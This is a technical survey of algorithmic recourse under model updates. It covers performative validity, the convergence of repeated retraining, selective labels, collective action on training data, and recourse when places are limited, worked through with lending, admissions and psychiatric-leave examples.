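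Suppose that 250 of them reapply, so that returning applicants make up 20% of the records. The group with degrees now has 750 members, of whom about 320 are qualified, or 43%. The updated model rejects all of them, including the 275 qualified people who had degrees from the start and never received any advice. The only applicants it still accepts are the self-taught. It doesn't even take 250 people, since 79 are enough, about 7% of the records. (The paper's appendix applies the 20% to the degree holders alone and gets 48%, which is also below the threshold.)

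Rejection selected people with low autonomy, and their new features hide this, so the problem arises without anyone gaming the model. Before they took the degree, their lack of GitHub activity revealed their low autonomy. Afterwards they are active like every other degree holder, so their activity is no longer evidence of their autonomy. The example also qualifies a claim behind the group version of improvement-focused recourse, that an ordinary model remains accurate for people who change only causes. The claim holds if the people who act are like everyone else with the same features, but here the employer sent only the least autonomous to university.

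König and colleagues find the example concerning because the advice is to change only a genuine cause of qualification. The two versions of improvement-focused recourse would handle it differently. The group version leaves out GitHub activity because a degree might change it, so it estimates a 55% chance of becoming qualified and recommends the degree to anyone aiming for 50%. The individual version accounts for the missing activity, estimates 18%, and recommends nothing. That spares 275 people a wasted degree but leaves them with no recourse.

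### An examination that stops measuring

The other example concerns advice to change an effect feature. A locked psychiatric facility has to decide which patients may go out for the day, so it predicts whether each of them is at risk of self-harm. It has a general risk score, $X_C$, and the result of a quick examination that day, $X_E$, which reflects the patient's mood. If higher numbers mean safer, the model is

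$$Y = X_C + U_Y, \qquad X_E = Y + U_E, \qquad L = 1 \text{ if } Y \ge 0$$

where $Y$ is how safe the patient is that day, and $U_Y$ and $U_E$ are unobserved influences such as the weather and the choice of questions. The general score and both influences are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. The chance that a patient is safe works out as $\Phi\big((x_C + x_E)/\sqrt{2}\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so with a threshold of 50% the facility accepts anyone whose two scores add up to at least zero.

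Suppose the recourse only tells patients to change their examination answers. A patient with a general score of −1 and an examination score of −0.5 has a 14% chance of being safe. They learn that an examination score of 1 would be enough, give better answers next time, and now appear to have a 50% chance. But the answers have no effect on the risk. Once the weather and the questions change, only the general score is informative about this patient, and it implies a 16% chance. When the facility refits its model, the boundary moves towards $x_C = 0$, and the facility again rejects everyone with a negative general score who followed the advice. In this example, that is about 80% of the patients it had turned down.

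The other 20% had a good general score and a bad day, so they are probably safe on a later day whatever they answer. They too would fail if the unobserved influences stayed the same. Each patient would then be exactly as safe as when the original model put their chance of being safe below 50%, so changing their examination scores can't raise the share who are safe.

König and colleagues prove that advice to change effect features always alters how the features predict the outcome for some of the people the original model accepts. Whether the change is large enough to get them rejected depends on their margin.

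### When advice about causes stays valid

The degree example shows that recommending changes only to causes doesn't guarantee performative validity. König and colleagues give two assumptions, either of which ensures it for any method that never recommends changing an effect feature.

One is that the unobserved influences are redrawn after recourse. If the weather and the exam questions are new, a rejection on Monday doesn't help predict Friday's result beyond what the features already show.

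The alternative is that the unobserved influences stay exactly the same, and that a person's features are as informative about those influences after the action as before. In the leave example, $x_E - x_C$ always equals $U_Y + U_E$. Suppose that treatment raises the general score of the patient at (−1, −0.5) by 0.75. This makes the patient safer by 0.75, which raises the examination score by 0.75 too, so the patient moves to (−0.25, 0.25). The difference between the two scores is still 0.5, as it is for a patient who had those scores all along, and both patients have a 50% chance of being safe. There is therefore no reason for the refitted model to treat them differently. The same holds for any linear model with additive noise, and for models in which the noise multiplies the other terms, where a ratio replaces the difference. It fails in the degree example, because GitHub activity is informative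 about autonomy only for people without a degree.

Most real cases probably lie between these two. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a student who fails an exam, is told to attend office hours, and retakes it two weeks later. The student's ability stays the same, but their sleep and stress may change. Earlier causal methods treat the retake as the same event with one thing changed.

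The leave example shows that partial persistence can make even a linear model's predictions wrong after recourse. Suppose the patient's underlying state, $U_Y$, persists and only the luck of the examination, $U_E$, is new. A patient starts at (−0.5, −1.5), and treatment raises their general score to 0.25. On average, their next examination score is then −0.25, so the two scores add up to zero and the model gives them a 50% chance of being safe. Their true chance is 33%, because the poor first examination was partly bad luck but also partly a sign of a poor underlying state, and the second examination doesn't cancel that evidence. Since the threshold is 50%, a refitted model that captures this rejects such patients, although they changed only a cause. The model can also underestimate a patient's chance. Someone who starts at (−2, −1) and raises their general score to −0.25 also gets an estimate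 of 50%, but their true chance is 67%.

An organisation would therefore need to know how much of what it can't observe carries over from one application to the next. Plečko and colleagues propose to estimate this from records of the same people before and after they act, which they call recourse data. Their method links a person's two results with a copula, a function that describes how closely two quantities move together. The method includes a test of whether the chosen copula fits and a fallback that doesn't use one. Lenders that keep the files of repeat applicants already have roughly this kind of data.

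### The experiments

König and colleagues tested the three kinds of recourse in six settings, each with one cause feature and one effect feature. Five are artificial and differ in how the features and the noise combine. The sixth is a college admission case, in which a linear model fitted to real student data predicts first-year grades. For each setting they:

1. trained a model on 100,000 records;
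2. computed recourse for 5,000 rejected applicants (1,000 in the college case);
3. used the known causal equations to work out what would happen to each applicant who followed it;
4. refitted the model on equal numbers of applicants after recourse, the same applicants before recourse, and accepted applicants;
5. compared how many returning applicants the old and new models accepted, using people left out of the refit.

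The table shows the change in the acceptance rate in percentage points, averaged over ten runs. Both versions of improvement-focused recourse had the same result.

| Setting | Counterfactual explanation | Causal recourse, individual | Causal recourse, group | Improvement-focused recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, additive noise | −94 | −93 | −90 | 0 |
| Linear, multiplicative noise | −85 | −85 | −85 | 0 |
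| Nonlinear, additive noise | −88 | −87 | −87 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, multiplicative noise | −1 | −16 | −1 | 0 |
| Cubic | −98 | −98 | −98 | 0 |
| College grades | −81 | −81 | −79 | 0 |

On this evidence, König and colleagues caution against both counterfactual explanations and causal recourse, and advise organisations to recommend only actions that can make the applicant better qualified.

The large losses depend on how the researchers set the cost of changing each feature. They gave features lower costs the later they come in the causal order, so that counterfactual explanations and causal recourse would pick the effect feature and the methods would visibly differ. The losses therefore measure how badly advice to change effects fares after a refit, not how often least-cost methods would give such advice. Such advice is probably common in cases like the GitHub one. When Avasarala and colleagues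 varied the costs in their own experiments but kept the causal diagram fixed, the recommended actions shifted to whichever features had low costs. A lender whose applicants find it easiest to change real causes of repayment would face much less risk from an ordinary method.

One row also conflicts with the paper's statement that the two standard methods cause severe invalidity in every setting. With nonlinear relations and multiplicative noise, the update lowered the acceptance rate of people who followed counterfactual explanations by only one percentage point, although they were on average 16 points less likely to be qualified than earlier applicants with the same features. The features in the artificial settings take only a few values, so the accepted combinations probably scored somewhat above the acceptance threshold.

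The zeros in the last column are less informative than they look, because the researchers kept the unobserved influences the same after recourse, and in that case the theorem already guarantees the result for the two linear settings. The theorem also covers the college setting, where the researchers replaced the real students with a linear model with additive noise. That setting also treats one admission feature as an effect of first-year grades, which makes sense only if the grades stand for an ability the student already had.

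The other three settings provide better evidence, because neither assumption holds there and improvement-focused recourse still lost nothing. In the cubic setting, people who followed the individual version were on average 21 points more likely to be qualified than earlier applicants with the same features. But none of the six settings resembles the degree example, so the experiments provide little evidence about how often advice of that kind fails.

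### What avoiding effect features costs

The surest protection in the theorem is to leave effect features out of both the decision and the advice. König and colleagues note that this may reduce accuracy considerably, and that whoever gives the advice may not control the model. In their degree example, a model that uses the degree and GitHub activity classifies 77.5% of the 1,000 applicants correctly, while one that uses only the degree classifies 55% correctly and rejects all 225 self-taught engineers.

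Under some conditions the loss disappears once people respond. In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) prove that a rule using only causes can be free of errors after people adapt to it, provided that everyone is able and willing to reach a region where they are qualified regardless of unobserved factors. The rule sets a demanding standard, and the people it would have wrongly rejected meet it and become qualified. In the degree example no such region exists, because someone with autonomy below 0.45 is unqualified with or without a degree. Where the condition fails, Góis and colleagues split the error into one part that comes from people changing their features and another that comes from ignoring informative ones. Relying on causes is better only if it reduces the first part by more than it adds to the second.

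Their model also shows why the assumption about hidden factors matters. Its misleading features share an unobserved common cause with the outcome, rather than being effects of it. For example, education might predict loan repayment only because people from wealthier families tend both to study longer and to repay. Someone who went back to college on a bank's advice would then be no more likely to repay, and the bank's next model could reflect this. A lender whose causal diagram had an arrow from education to repayment would have given this advice in good faith. König and colleagues rule out such cases by assumption and leave incomplete causal knowledge and hidden common causes to later work. Avasarala and colleagues, writing a year later, still assume a known diagram.

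### Whose outcomes the decision maker sees

The mixture contains the true qualification of every applicant, including those the original model rejected. A real lender never finds out whether the people it turned down would have repaid. It has to accept some returning applicants before its next model can learn that they default more often. The first people to finish their recourse would therefore get loans under the old model, and those who took longer would be rejected. In the degree example, someone who studied part-time would be worse off than someone who did the same degree full-time, even if they ended up equally qualified.

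The result depends heavily on what the lender records about the early returners. In *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse*, Altmeyer, Dobiczek and colleagues (2023) ran an earlier set of simulations in which everyone who followed the advice counted as a good applicant from then on. The boundary moved the other way. With each update, the model accepted more people and required smaller changes for acceptance, so recourse stayed valid while the pool of accepted applicants got worse.

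They repeated this for 50 rounds, each time giving recourse to 5% of the rejected people. On one artificial dataset, the final models classified up to nearly a quarter of the people differently from the originals. Even with the recourse methods that changed the model least, a standard measure of accuracy on untouched data fell by 5 to 10 points.

Altmeyer and colleagues expect the organisation to bear the losses at first, as when a bank lends to more borrowers and more of them default. But they also imagine a university that notices more of its new students failing and stops offering recourse, so later applicants lose out even though the advice itself has not changed.

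The two results are compatible if they differ only in timing. If a bank counts everyone it accepts as a success, its decision boundary will loosen until defaults appear in its records and the next refit tightens it again. Loans take years to go bad, so an applicant who asks for advice while the boundary is loose could get a target that is too easy and reapply after the boundary has tightened.

Even correct labels and a perfect causal diagram would not protect applicants if the acceptance threshold moved. König and colleagues hold the threshold $t_c$ fixed, which suits a bank that will lend to anyone who is likely enough to repay. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (2026) instead keeps the scoring fixed and studies how recommendations raise the threshold when capacity is limited. An applicant could then become better qualified, keep the same score after a refit, and still be rejected.

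König and colleagues also follow the applicants through only one piece of advice and one refit. People rejected by the updated model would presumably ask for advice again, now based on a model already refitted to the last round. The paper leaves open whether different kinds of recourse would ever reach a stable pattern.

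## Repeated retraining and stable models

A decision maker that keeps refitting its model to people's responses may reach a model that the next refit leaves unchanged. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt worked out in 2020 when this happens. Their subject, which they called *performative prediction*, covers any prediction that changes the data it describes, such as a credit score or a traffic forecast that sends drivers onto the recommended road until it jams. Someone acting on recourse needs to know how much the decision rule will change before they reapply.

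### A cutoff that rises with people's responses

Suppose a bank wants borrowers who have at least £10,000 of their own savings. It sees only account balances, so it sets its cutoff at the average balance of past borrowers who turned out to be only just creditworthy. At first that is £10,000. Once the cutoff is public, every applicant borrows half of it from relatives on the day they apply, and someone with £10,000 of their own now shows £15,000. In thousands of pounds, each refit gives

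$$c_{t+1} = 10 + \tfrac{1}{2}\, c_t$$

Repeated refitting moves the cutoff from 10 to 15, then 17.5, then 18.75, approaching 20. A refit leaves the cutoff unchanged at 20, because 10 + 20/2 = 20.

If the bank tells an applicant to reach £10,000 and refits the model once before they return, the cutoff will be £15,000. If it refits four times, the cutoff will be about £19,400. After ten refits the cutoff is about £19,990, and an applicant advised then will find it only about £5 higher after the next refit. Early applicants could have aimed for £20,000 and qualified under every later version, but nobody had told them the cutoff was approaching that level.

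Once a cutoff is stable, applicants' responses don't move it any further. Applicants who follow advice based on it will meet the same rule when they return, provided that the population, the economy and the way people respond also stay the same. Stability doesn't help people who got their advice before the cutoff stabilised. Their protection depends on whether their recourse survives each refit, which is the subject of performative validity. A stable rule can also be harsh. At a cutoff of 20, the bank accepts exactly the people it originally wanted, but each of them has to borrow £10,000 for a day to get a loan. An applicant with no rich relatives to borrow from needs twice the savings.

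### Stable models and optimal models

In the general framework, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of records that appears once the decision maker deploys that model. Each record $z$ holds a person's features and outcome, and the loss $\ell(z; \theta)$ measures how badly the model does on it. Refitting over and over, which Perdomo and colleagues call *repeated risk minimisation*, means

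$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

A model is *performatively stable* if this retraining step returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if it minimises $\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)]$, where $\theta$ appears in both the data distribution and the loss, so the choice of model accounts for its effect on people.

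A stable model and an optimal model can differ. Suppose that 10% of a bank's borrowers would default anyway. The bank charges more interest when it predicts more defaults, and the extra interest adds half of the predicted rate to the default rate. With repeated retraining, its predictions go from 10% to 15% to 17.5% and approach a stable 20%. That prediction is accurate, but the extra interest causes half of the defaults. Its average squared error, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0, is 0.16. If the bank predicted no defaults, 10% of its borrowers would default and the error would be 0.10, the lowest possible. That model is optimal but not stable, because an ordinary refit would raise the prediction to 10%, and further refits would move it back towards 20%.

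### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that refitting converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The *sensitivity* $\varepsilon$ limits how far people's data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The *curvature* $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values, and $\beta$ limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data move by one unit.

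If one refit changes the model by one unit, the data move by at most $\varepsilon$, which changes the slope of the loss by at most $\varepsilon\beta$. With curvature $\gamma$, the minimum of the loss then moves by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, and so does the model at the next refit. When $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, each change is smaller than the last. In the savings example, the loss is the squared gap between the cutoff and the balance, so $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is ½, so each change is half the size of the one before. According to the survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), the improvement a refit makes on today's data has to outweigh the shift it causes.

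A second survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), stresses that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the three conditions on sensitivity, curvature and smoothness fails. If applicants borrowed one and a half times the cutoff, successive refits would give 10, 25, 47.5 and 81.25, and the values would keep growing.

Retraining can also cycle for ever. Suppose applicants borrow £10,000 if the cutoff is below 15 and otherwise give up and borrow nothing. The cutoff then alternates between 10 and 20, and no value is stable. Someone advised when the cutoff is 10 may face a cutoff of 20 when they reapply. Someone advised when it is 20 may do twice the work they needed to, because the cutoff has dropped to 10 by the time they return. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives another example in which no stable model exists.

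Without sudden jumps like this, a stable model exists however strongly people respond. But *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) cites a proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding one is PPAD-hard when $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is appreciably above 1. This means it is at least as hard as finding an equilibrium of a general game, which computer scientists believe no efficient method can do.

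The same paper describes Farina and Perdomo's way around this. The decision maker updates with a *no-regret* algorithm, whose average loss ends up close to that of the best fixed model in hindsight. A random draw from all the models it has deployed is then approximately stable, however people respond. In the circular example, a bank that adjusted its cutoff slightly each time would end up hovering around 15. This gives applicants a weaker guarantee because, although the mixture is stable, the model used to assess them when they return may not be the one their advice was based on.

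Hardt, one of the four who proposed the framework, has since studied strong responses. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) assumes that outcomes are the sum of a fixed part and a multiple of the current prediction, as in the default example. Two refits are then enough to calculate the limit of retraining. The cutoffs 10, 15 and 17.5 rise by 5 and then 2.5, so the multiple is 2.5/5 = ½ and the limit is (15 − ½ × 10)/(1 − ½) = 20. The bank could then tell its next applicant to aim for 20, or move its cutoff there at once. This shortcut fails if the fixed part or people's responses change between refits, as they probably do in real lending.

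Hardt also proves that a penalty on large predictions makes retraining converge however strong the response is, as long as the response is self-reinforcing. If applicants borrow 1.5 times the cutoff and the penalty halves the result of each refit, the cutoff becomes £5,000 plus 0.75 times the previous one and settles at £20,000. But applicants would then borrow £30,000 each, so the cutoff would exclude nobody. The penalty preserves the ranking of cases, which is enough for a site recommending videos, but a bank with a cutoff also needs the level to be right.

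### Recourse as the source of the feedback

Avasarala and colleagues put recourse inside this framework. Their model scores people by a weighted sum of features with weights $w$, and recommends the action that gains the most score after subtracting the effort:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a\; \Big\{ w^\top\big(x + G_x^\top a\big) - \tfrac{1}{\kappa}\, a^\top C a \Big\} = \frac{\kappa}{2}\, C^{-1} G_x w$$

The matrix $C$ holds the cost of changing each feature, and $G_x$ describes how a change in one feature affects the others. A larger $\kappa$ lowers the cost of effort, so people respond more strongly. Suppose that salary and savings both have a weight of 1 and a cost of 1, that $\kappa$ is 1, and that each extra pound of salary adds 30p to savings. The formula recommends raising salary by 0.65 and savings by 0.5. The higher salary adds another 0.195 to savings, so savings rise by 0.695 in total and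 the score rises by 1.345. If only salary affects repayment, also with a weight of 1, the person's actual ability to repay has risen by 0.65.

The next model has to correct for the difference of 0.695. Avasarala and colleagues prove that repeated refitting settles if

$$\kappa < \frac{\gamma}{\beta\Lambda}, \qquad \Lambda = \|G_x\|^2\,\|C^{-1}\| + \|G_x\|\,\|C^{-1}\|\,\|G_y\|$$

where $G_y$ describes how actions affect the outcome. Retraining is therefore less certain to settle when changes are cheap or when one change sets off many others.

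They tested this on two datasets. One was a partly artificial set of loan applications with seven features, and the other described 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card holders, with the features condensed to six. On the loan data, refitting converged quickly at low values of $\kappa$ but did not converge at 5, 10 or 15. On the Taiwanese data, it converged within a few rounds at every value they tried. Because the theorem relies on a worst-case estimate of $\beta$, it guaranteed convergence on both datasets only for $\kappa$ below about $10^{-8}$, a level at which people hardly respond to the advice. A lender would therefore have to monitor its successive models to find out whether they are converging.

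Taking one small step towards the new best model at each update, instead of refitting completely, also helped. This version made steady progress on both datasets, though in some settings it was still short of the stopping point after 1,000 steps. This suggests that the full refits on the loan data were overshooting. If a bank's cutoff refits to 50 minus one and a half times its previous value, the stable point is 20, but full refits from 10 give 35 and then −2.5, moving further from 20 each time. If the bank moved only a fifth of the way at each update, the cutoff would go from 10 to 15, 17.5 and 18.75. Small steps don't help when responses reinforce the change, as in the example where applicants borrow one and a half times the cutoff.

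When people responded strongly, the settled model did much better than one that ignored responses, and it was close to the best model the researchers found by random search. This result has limited bearing on recourse because the formula for $a^*$ contains the weights but not the person's features, so everyone gets the same advice, including people the model already accepts. The whole population then moves by the same amount, and the pattern linking features to repayment stays the same. A model with a free constant term could correct for this shift in one refit, by subtracting 0.695 from every score in the example and leaving the weights unchanged. The model in the paper has no such term, so its weights have to adjust instead. In real recourse, only rejected people move, by different amounts, and they cluster at the threshold.

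### Simulations in which followers shift the model

Altmeyer and colleagues, who simulated that kind of recourse and found that the boundary loosened round after round, point out that each update can also change the decision for people who never received any advice. One person's recourse therefore imposes a cost on others that the usual optimisation leaves out, and they propose adding it:

$$\min_{x'}\; \text{loss}\big(f(x'), y'\big) + \lambda_1\, \text{cost}(x') + \lambda_2\, \text{extcost}(x')$$

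The last term represents the harm to everyone else. In the savings example, it would be how much each person's borrowing helps to raise the next cutoff. The researchers don't settle on one formula for it. They found that recourse methods that search among realistic profiles generally shifted the model least, while the search method of Wachter and colleagues shifted it more. Logistic regression models shifted more than neural networks.

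Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Endogenous Data Drift in Adaptive Models with Recourse-Seeking Users*, ran a similar loop and found the opposite drift. In each round, they:

1. drew people from a mixture of the original population and the previous round's;
2. had some of the rejected people carry out their recourse;
3. labelled the half with the highest scores as accepted and the rest as rejected, because places were limited;
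4. trained the next model on those labels.

After a few rounds of retraining, most of the models would have accepted almost nobody from the original population. The highest acceptance rate, for a neural network on artificial data, would have been below one in five. Of the people who followed advice from a logistic regression, 31% to 34% were rejected by the next version of the model. For neural networks, the figure was 46% to 65%.

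The two simulations drift in opposite directions because Altmeyer and colleagues labelled every follower a good applicant, while Liu and colleagues labelled many of them failures. Liu and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a follower who is still rejected makes the next logistic model stricter. Their analysis shows that the standard can rise or fall when a follower instead takes someone else's place. Neither simulation includes data on whether the followers repaid, so a real lender's model could drift either way.

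Liu and colleagues combined two remedies. The first spreads acceptances across different kinds of high-scoring applicants by choosing at random but favoring those with few similar rivals. The second penalizes the model for differing from its recent versions. The table compares the combination with plain ranking. "Failures" are the followers whom the next model rejected.

| Dataset | Model | Average cost, ranking | Average cost, remedies | Failures, ranking | Failures, remedies |
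|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Logistic regression | 0.60 | 0.15 | 32% | 41% |
| Artificial | Neural network | 1.46 | 0.61 | 65% | 53% |
| Credit | Logistic regression | 0.98 | 0.42 | 34% | 43% |
| Credit | Neural network | 1.24 | 0.26 | 46% | 47% |
| Credit-card defaults | Logistic regression | 0.75 | 0.18 | 31% | 45% |
| Credit-card defaults | Neural network | 1.22 | 0.40 | 49% | 58% |

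The remedies greatly reduced the cost of recourse but made it less reliable in five of the six cases. On the artificial data with logistic regression, for example, the cost per successful attempt falls from about 0.88 to 0.25. The trade may therefore be good for someone who can try several times, but it is bad for someone who gets only one chance.

### Retraining on accepted people only

The convergence theorem assumes that the lender sees everyone's outcomes, but a real lender sees only those of the people it accepts. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining on accepted people alone can end as far from the true stable model as the allowed range of models permits, even if nobody responds to the model.

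Their proof uses a small example. One feature $x$ is −1 for nine applicants in ten and 1 for the rest, and all of them would repay. The score is $\theta x$, the bank accepts scores of zero or more, and $\theta$ can be anything from 0 to some maximum. If the bank saw everyone's outcomes, it would refit to $\theta = 0$ and accept everybody. But if it starts with any positive $\theta$, it accepts only the people with $x = 1$, sees that they all repay, and refits to the maximum. It then keeps rejecting the other nine in ten, and every refit gives the same $\theta$. The example is contrived, since the model can't use negative weights or a constant, but it shows that a rule can look stable to the bank only because the bank never sees whether the people it rejects would have repaid.

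The remedy from Valdrighi and colleagues uses real outcomes for accepted people and estimates a range of possible repayment rates for everyone else from the nearest accepted applicants. If people with a certain profile repay 70% of the time, and the rate can change by at most 15 percentage points per unit of distance, a rejected person one unit away has a rate between 55% and 85%. The bank then picks the model with the best worst-case performance across these ranges. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that this procedure stays within a bounded distance of the true stable model, though it may never settle on one model.

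In a lending simulation with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, their method ended closer to the stable model than any alternative they tested, including training on accepted people only. Its weights were on average 0.212 away from the stable model's. When the researchers overestimated by 50% how fast repayment rates change, the distance rose to 0.282.

A bank can't work out that rate of change from accepted people alone, so in one test the researchers estimated it by accepting a few applicants at random. A bank that did the same would also learn whether people who followed its advice repay, including those its latest model would reject. The main simulation assumes that people with the same features repay at the same rate whichever model the bank uses, so it leaves out gaming.

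### Groups that use the update

In the examples so far, people respond to the model individually and don't try to influence its updates. Creager and Zemel (2021) ask in *Online Algorithmic Recourse by Collective Action* whether a group could use the update to help someone the model has turned down. They imagine a school district with two high schools and a model that assigns each student to the school where it predicts they will do best. Ambitious students from one neighborhood want the school with more advanced courses, but the model sends them to the other because they do few extracurricular activities. Under ordinary recourse, they would be advised to do more activities. Instead, students already at the school with advanced courses could under-report their own activities. Next year's model, trained on their records, would then stop treating activities as a sign of who does well there.

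The group solves

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta(\Delta)}(x_\dagger),\, \tilde{y}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta(\Delta) = \arg\min_{\theta} R(\theta,\, X + \Delta,\, Y), \quad \|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon$$

where $x_\dagger$ is the person they want to help and $\tilde{y}$ is the decision that person wants. $\Delta$ collects the small changes $\delta_i$ that each member makes to their own features in the training data $X$, and $R$ is the error that the decision maker minimises when it refits to those features and the outcomes $Y$. Unlike in strategic classification, the group moves first. Performative prediction takes people's responses as given, whereas this group chooses its response to get the model it wants.

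Creager and Zemel tested the idea on measurements of 150 flowers and on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, using a classifier that assigns each case to the class with the nearest average. Collective changes worked better than individual ones at every size they allowed. To see why, suppose that accepted people average (2, 0) on two features and rejected people average (0, 0), so the boundary is at $x_1 = 1$. An applicant at (0.8, 3) who can move by only 0.15 reaches (0.95, 3) and is still rejected. If instead every accepted person moves 0.15 towards the applicant and every rejected person moves 0.15 away, the boundary tilts and the applicant is accepted without moving.

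The comparison favours the group, because each member may change as much as the individual does. In the digits experiment, 60,000 cases changed to help one. The experiments also assumed that everyone cooperates and knows the loss function the decision maker minimises. Later research relaxes some of these conditions. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) credits Hardt and others (2023) with formalising how even a small coordinated group can steer a model by planting a signal in its data or erasing one. It also describes a campaign in which DoorDash drivers jointly turned down low-paying orders to make the company's algorithm raise its prices. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) studies several groups that act on the same classifier at once, each with only partial knowledge of the others.

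A group that succeeds can cancel other people's recourse. In the two-feature example, someone who had followed earlier advice to reach (1.2, −3) was 0.2 past the old boundary. The update that accepts the applicant at (0.8, 3) rejects that person.

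## Limited places: when the cutoff rises and the model does not change

A bank that lends to everyone above a fixed score can approve any number of people who follow its advice, but a university with 40 places admits only the 40 applicants with the highest scores. The university's cutoff is the score of the last person admitted, so it changes with the competition even if nobody refits the model.

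Suppose 100 people apply for 40 places at a university. The university rejects 60 and tells each of them how to reach the cutoff. By the next round 30 have done so, so 70 people now have scores that would have got them in the first time, and 30 of those 70 must miss out. If the 30 who improved stopped exactly at the old cutoff, as they would by following least-cost recourse, the 39 people above it keep their places and the 30 tie with the one person who was already there. Those 31 people compete for one place, and each has about a 3% chance if the tie is broken at random. If the 30 had instead overtaken everyone admitted the first time, they would all get in, and 30 of the original 40 would lose their places.

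However hard they work, the 60 cannot take more than 40 places, so at most 40/60, or about 67%, of them can succeed. If a share $\alpha$ of all applicants gets a place, the ceiling on success among those first rejected is

$$\min\Big\{1,\; \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\Big\}$$

which falls to 25% when there is room for one applicant in five. Even the 67% is hardly attainable, since it requires every person admitted the first time to lose their place. Recourse can change who gets the places but not how many there are.

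The example assumes that the people admitted the first time must compete again, as holders of an annual grant might. But students and borrowers usually leave the applicant pool once they are accepted, and new applicants join it.

### A crowd at the cutoff

Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, simulated such a queue. Each run started with 100 applicants and went on for 50 rounds, and in every round:

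1. a fixed model scored everyone, and the top 10 got a place and left;
2. the others received advice on how to reach the score of the tenth person;
3. some of them acted on it;
4. between 8 and 12 new applicants joined.

To measure how often the advice kept its promise, they defined *recourse reliability*:

$$RR_t = \frac{|C_t \cap P_t|}{|C_t|}$$

Here $C_t$ is the group of returning applicants who now score at least as high as the previous round's cutoff and so expect a place. $P_t$ is the group who get a place. In the 100-applicant example, where the followers raise their scores only to the old cutoff, reliability is 3%.

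In the simplest version, people either carried out the advice exactly or did nothing. Reliability tended to fall over the 50 rounds in every setting, and it was close to zero once people had at least an even chance of acting and nine or more newcomers arrived each round. But the cutoff barely moved. The likely reason is that everyone who follows the advice lands on the same score. Those who miss out stay at that score, more people join them in the next round, and no more than ten places open each time. If all 90 people rejected in the first round act, at most 10 of them (11%) can get in at the second. A steady cutoff therefore doesn't show that an organisation's advice is working.

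Reliability was generally better when people could overshoot or undershoot the advice, because fewer of them tied, but it varied widely from round to round. When there were fewer newcomers than places, the cutoff fell, so the advice was safe but people who followed it did more work than they needed to. Reliability was worse when people close to the cutoff were the most likely to act. It also fell when advice was easier to follow, because more people followed it and each had a worse chance. One passage in the paper describes this last effect the other way round, but that reverses the paper's own definition of the parameter, which the results fit.

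The simulations use two artificial features and a model trained on random labels, so the scores don't measure anything real. This matters little for the crowding, which depends only on the ranking and the number of places.

### Aiming above the old cutoff

If reaching the old cutoff isn't enough, the decision maker could recommend a higher one. The method in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* makes two choices for each rejected person: what score they should aim for, and whether to advise them at all. It looks for the choices that minimise

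$$C - \lambda V$$

where $V$ is the share of the rejected who are accepted in the next round, $C$ is the average effort per rejected person, including the effort of people who act and still fail, and $\lambda$ sets how much success is worth. Nobody can spend more than a fixed budget of effort, and people who couldn't reach even the old cutoff within it never receive advice. Everyone who gets advice follows it, and the people accepted the first time compete again without changing anything.

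Each recommendation affects everyone else's chances. To account for this, the training algorithm replaces the yes-or-no decision with a smooth probability of acceptance $a_i$ for each applicant $i$, and sets the cutoff $\hat t$ so that the probabilities add up to the number of places, $k$. Raising one person's target increases that person's probability, so $\hat t$ must rise enough to lower everyone's probabilities by the same total. The algorithm uses calculus to find the size of this rise and takes it into account when adjusting the targets.

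The experiments used four real datasets, on incomes and credit, and two artificial ones. By default, 40% of applicants got a place, so the ceiling was 67%, as in the earlier example. Following advice to reach the old cutoff took effort but barely improved people's chances compared with doing nothing.

Higher targets worked much better when people could make larger changes to their features. Changes were measured so that one standard deviation in a single feature counts as 1. On income data from California, raising the budget for changes from 0.25 to 1.5 raised the success rate from 9.6% to 51.4%. The average change grew proportionally far more, from 0.05 to 1.11. With 100 applicants, a success rate of 51.4% would mean that about 31 of the 60 people rejected the first time got in, and about 31 of the 40 accepted the first time lost their places.

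A common target for everyone achieved about the same success rate at a cost of 0.61. A common target should be hard to beat, because the next round will have one cutoff, and people who aim above it do unnecessary work while those who aim below it fail. Across the datasets, personalised targets reached the highest success rates but pushed most people close to the limit of their budget. For one value of $\lambda$, the average recipient used 0.70 to 0.75 out of a possible 0.75, compared with 0.51 to 0.58 under a common target.

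Choosing whom to advise was more clearly useful. On one artificial dataset, giving the same personalised targets to every rejected person who could reach them, instead of only a selected group, raised the average effort from 0.148 to 0.223, while the success rate rose only from 13.9% to 14.4%. Almost all of the extra effort went into attempts that failed.

But on US census data, the policy advised about 84% of the rejected men who could have reached the old cutoff and only 67% of the corresponding women. The success rate rose by 23 percentage points for men and 11 for women. The average cost was lower for women (0.161 against 0.276), partly because fewer of them got advice. The cost per unit of gain in success was about 1.4 for women and 1.2 for men. The objective $C - \lambda V$ has no term for equal treatment, so a gap like this is unsurprising.

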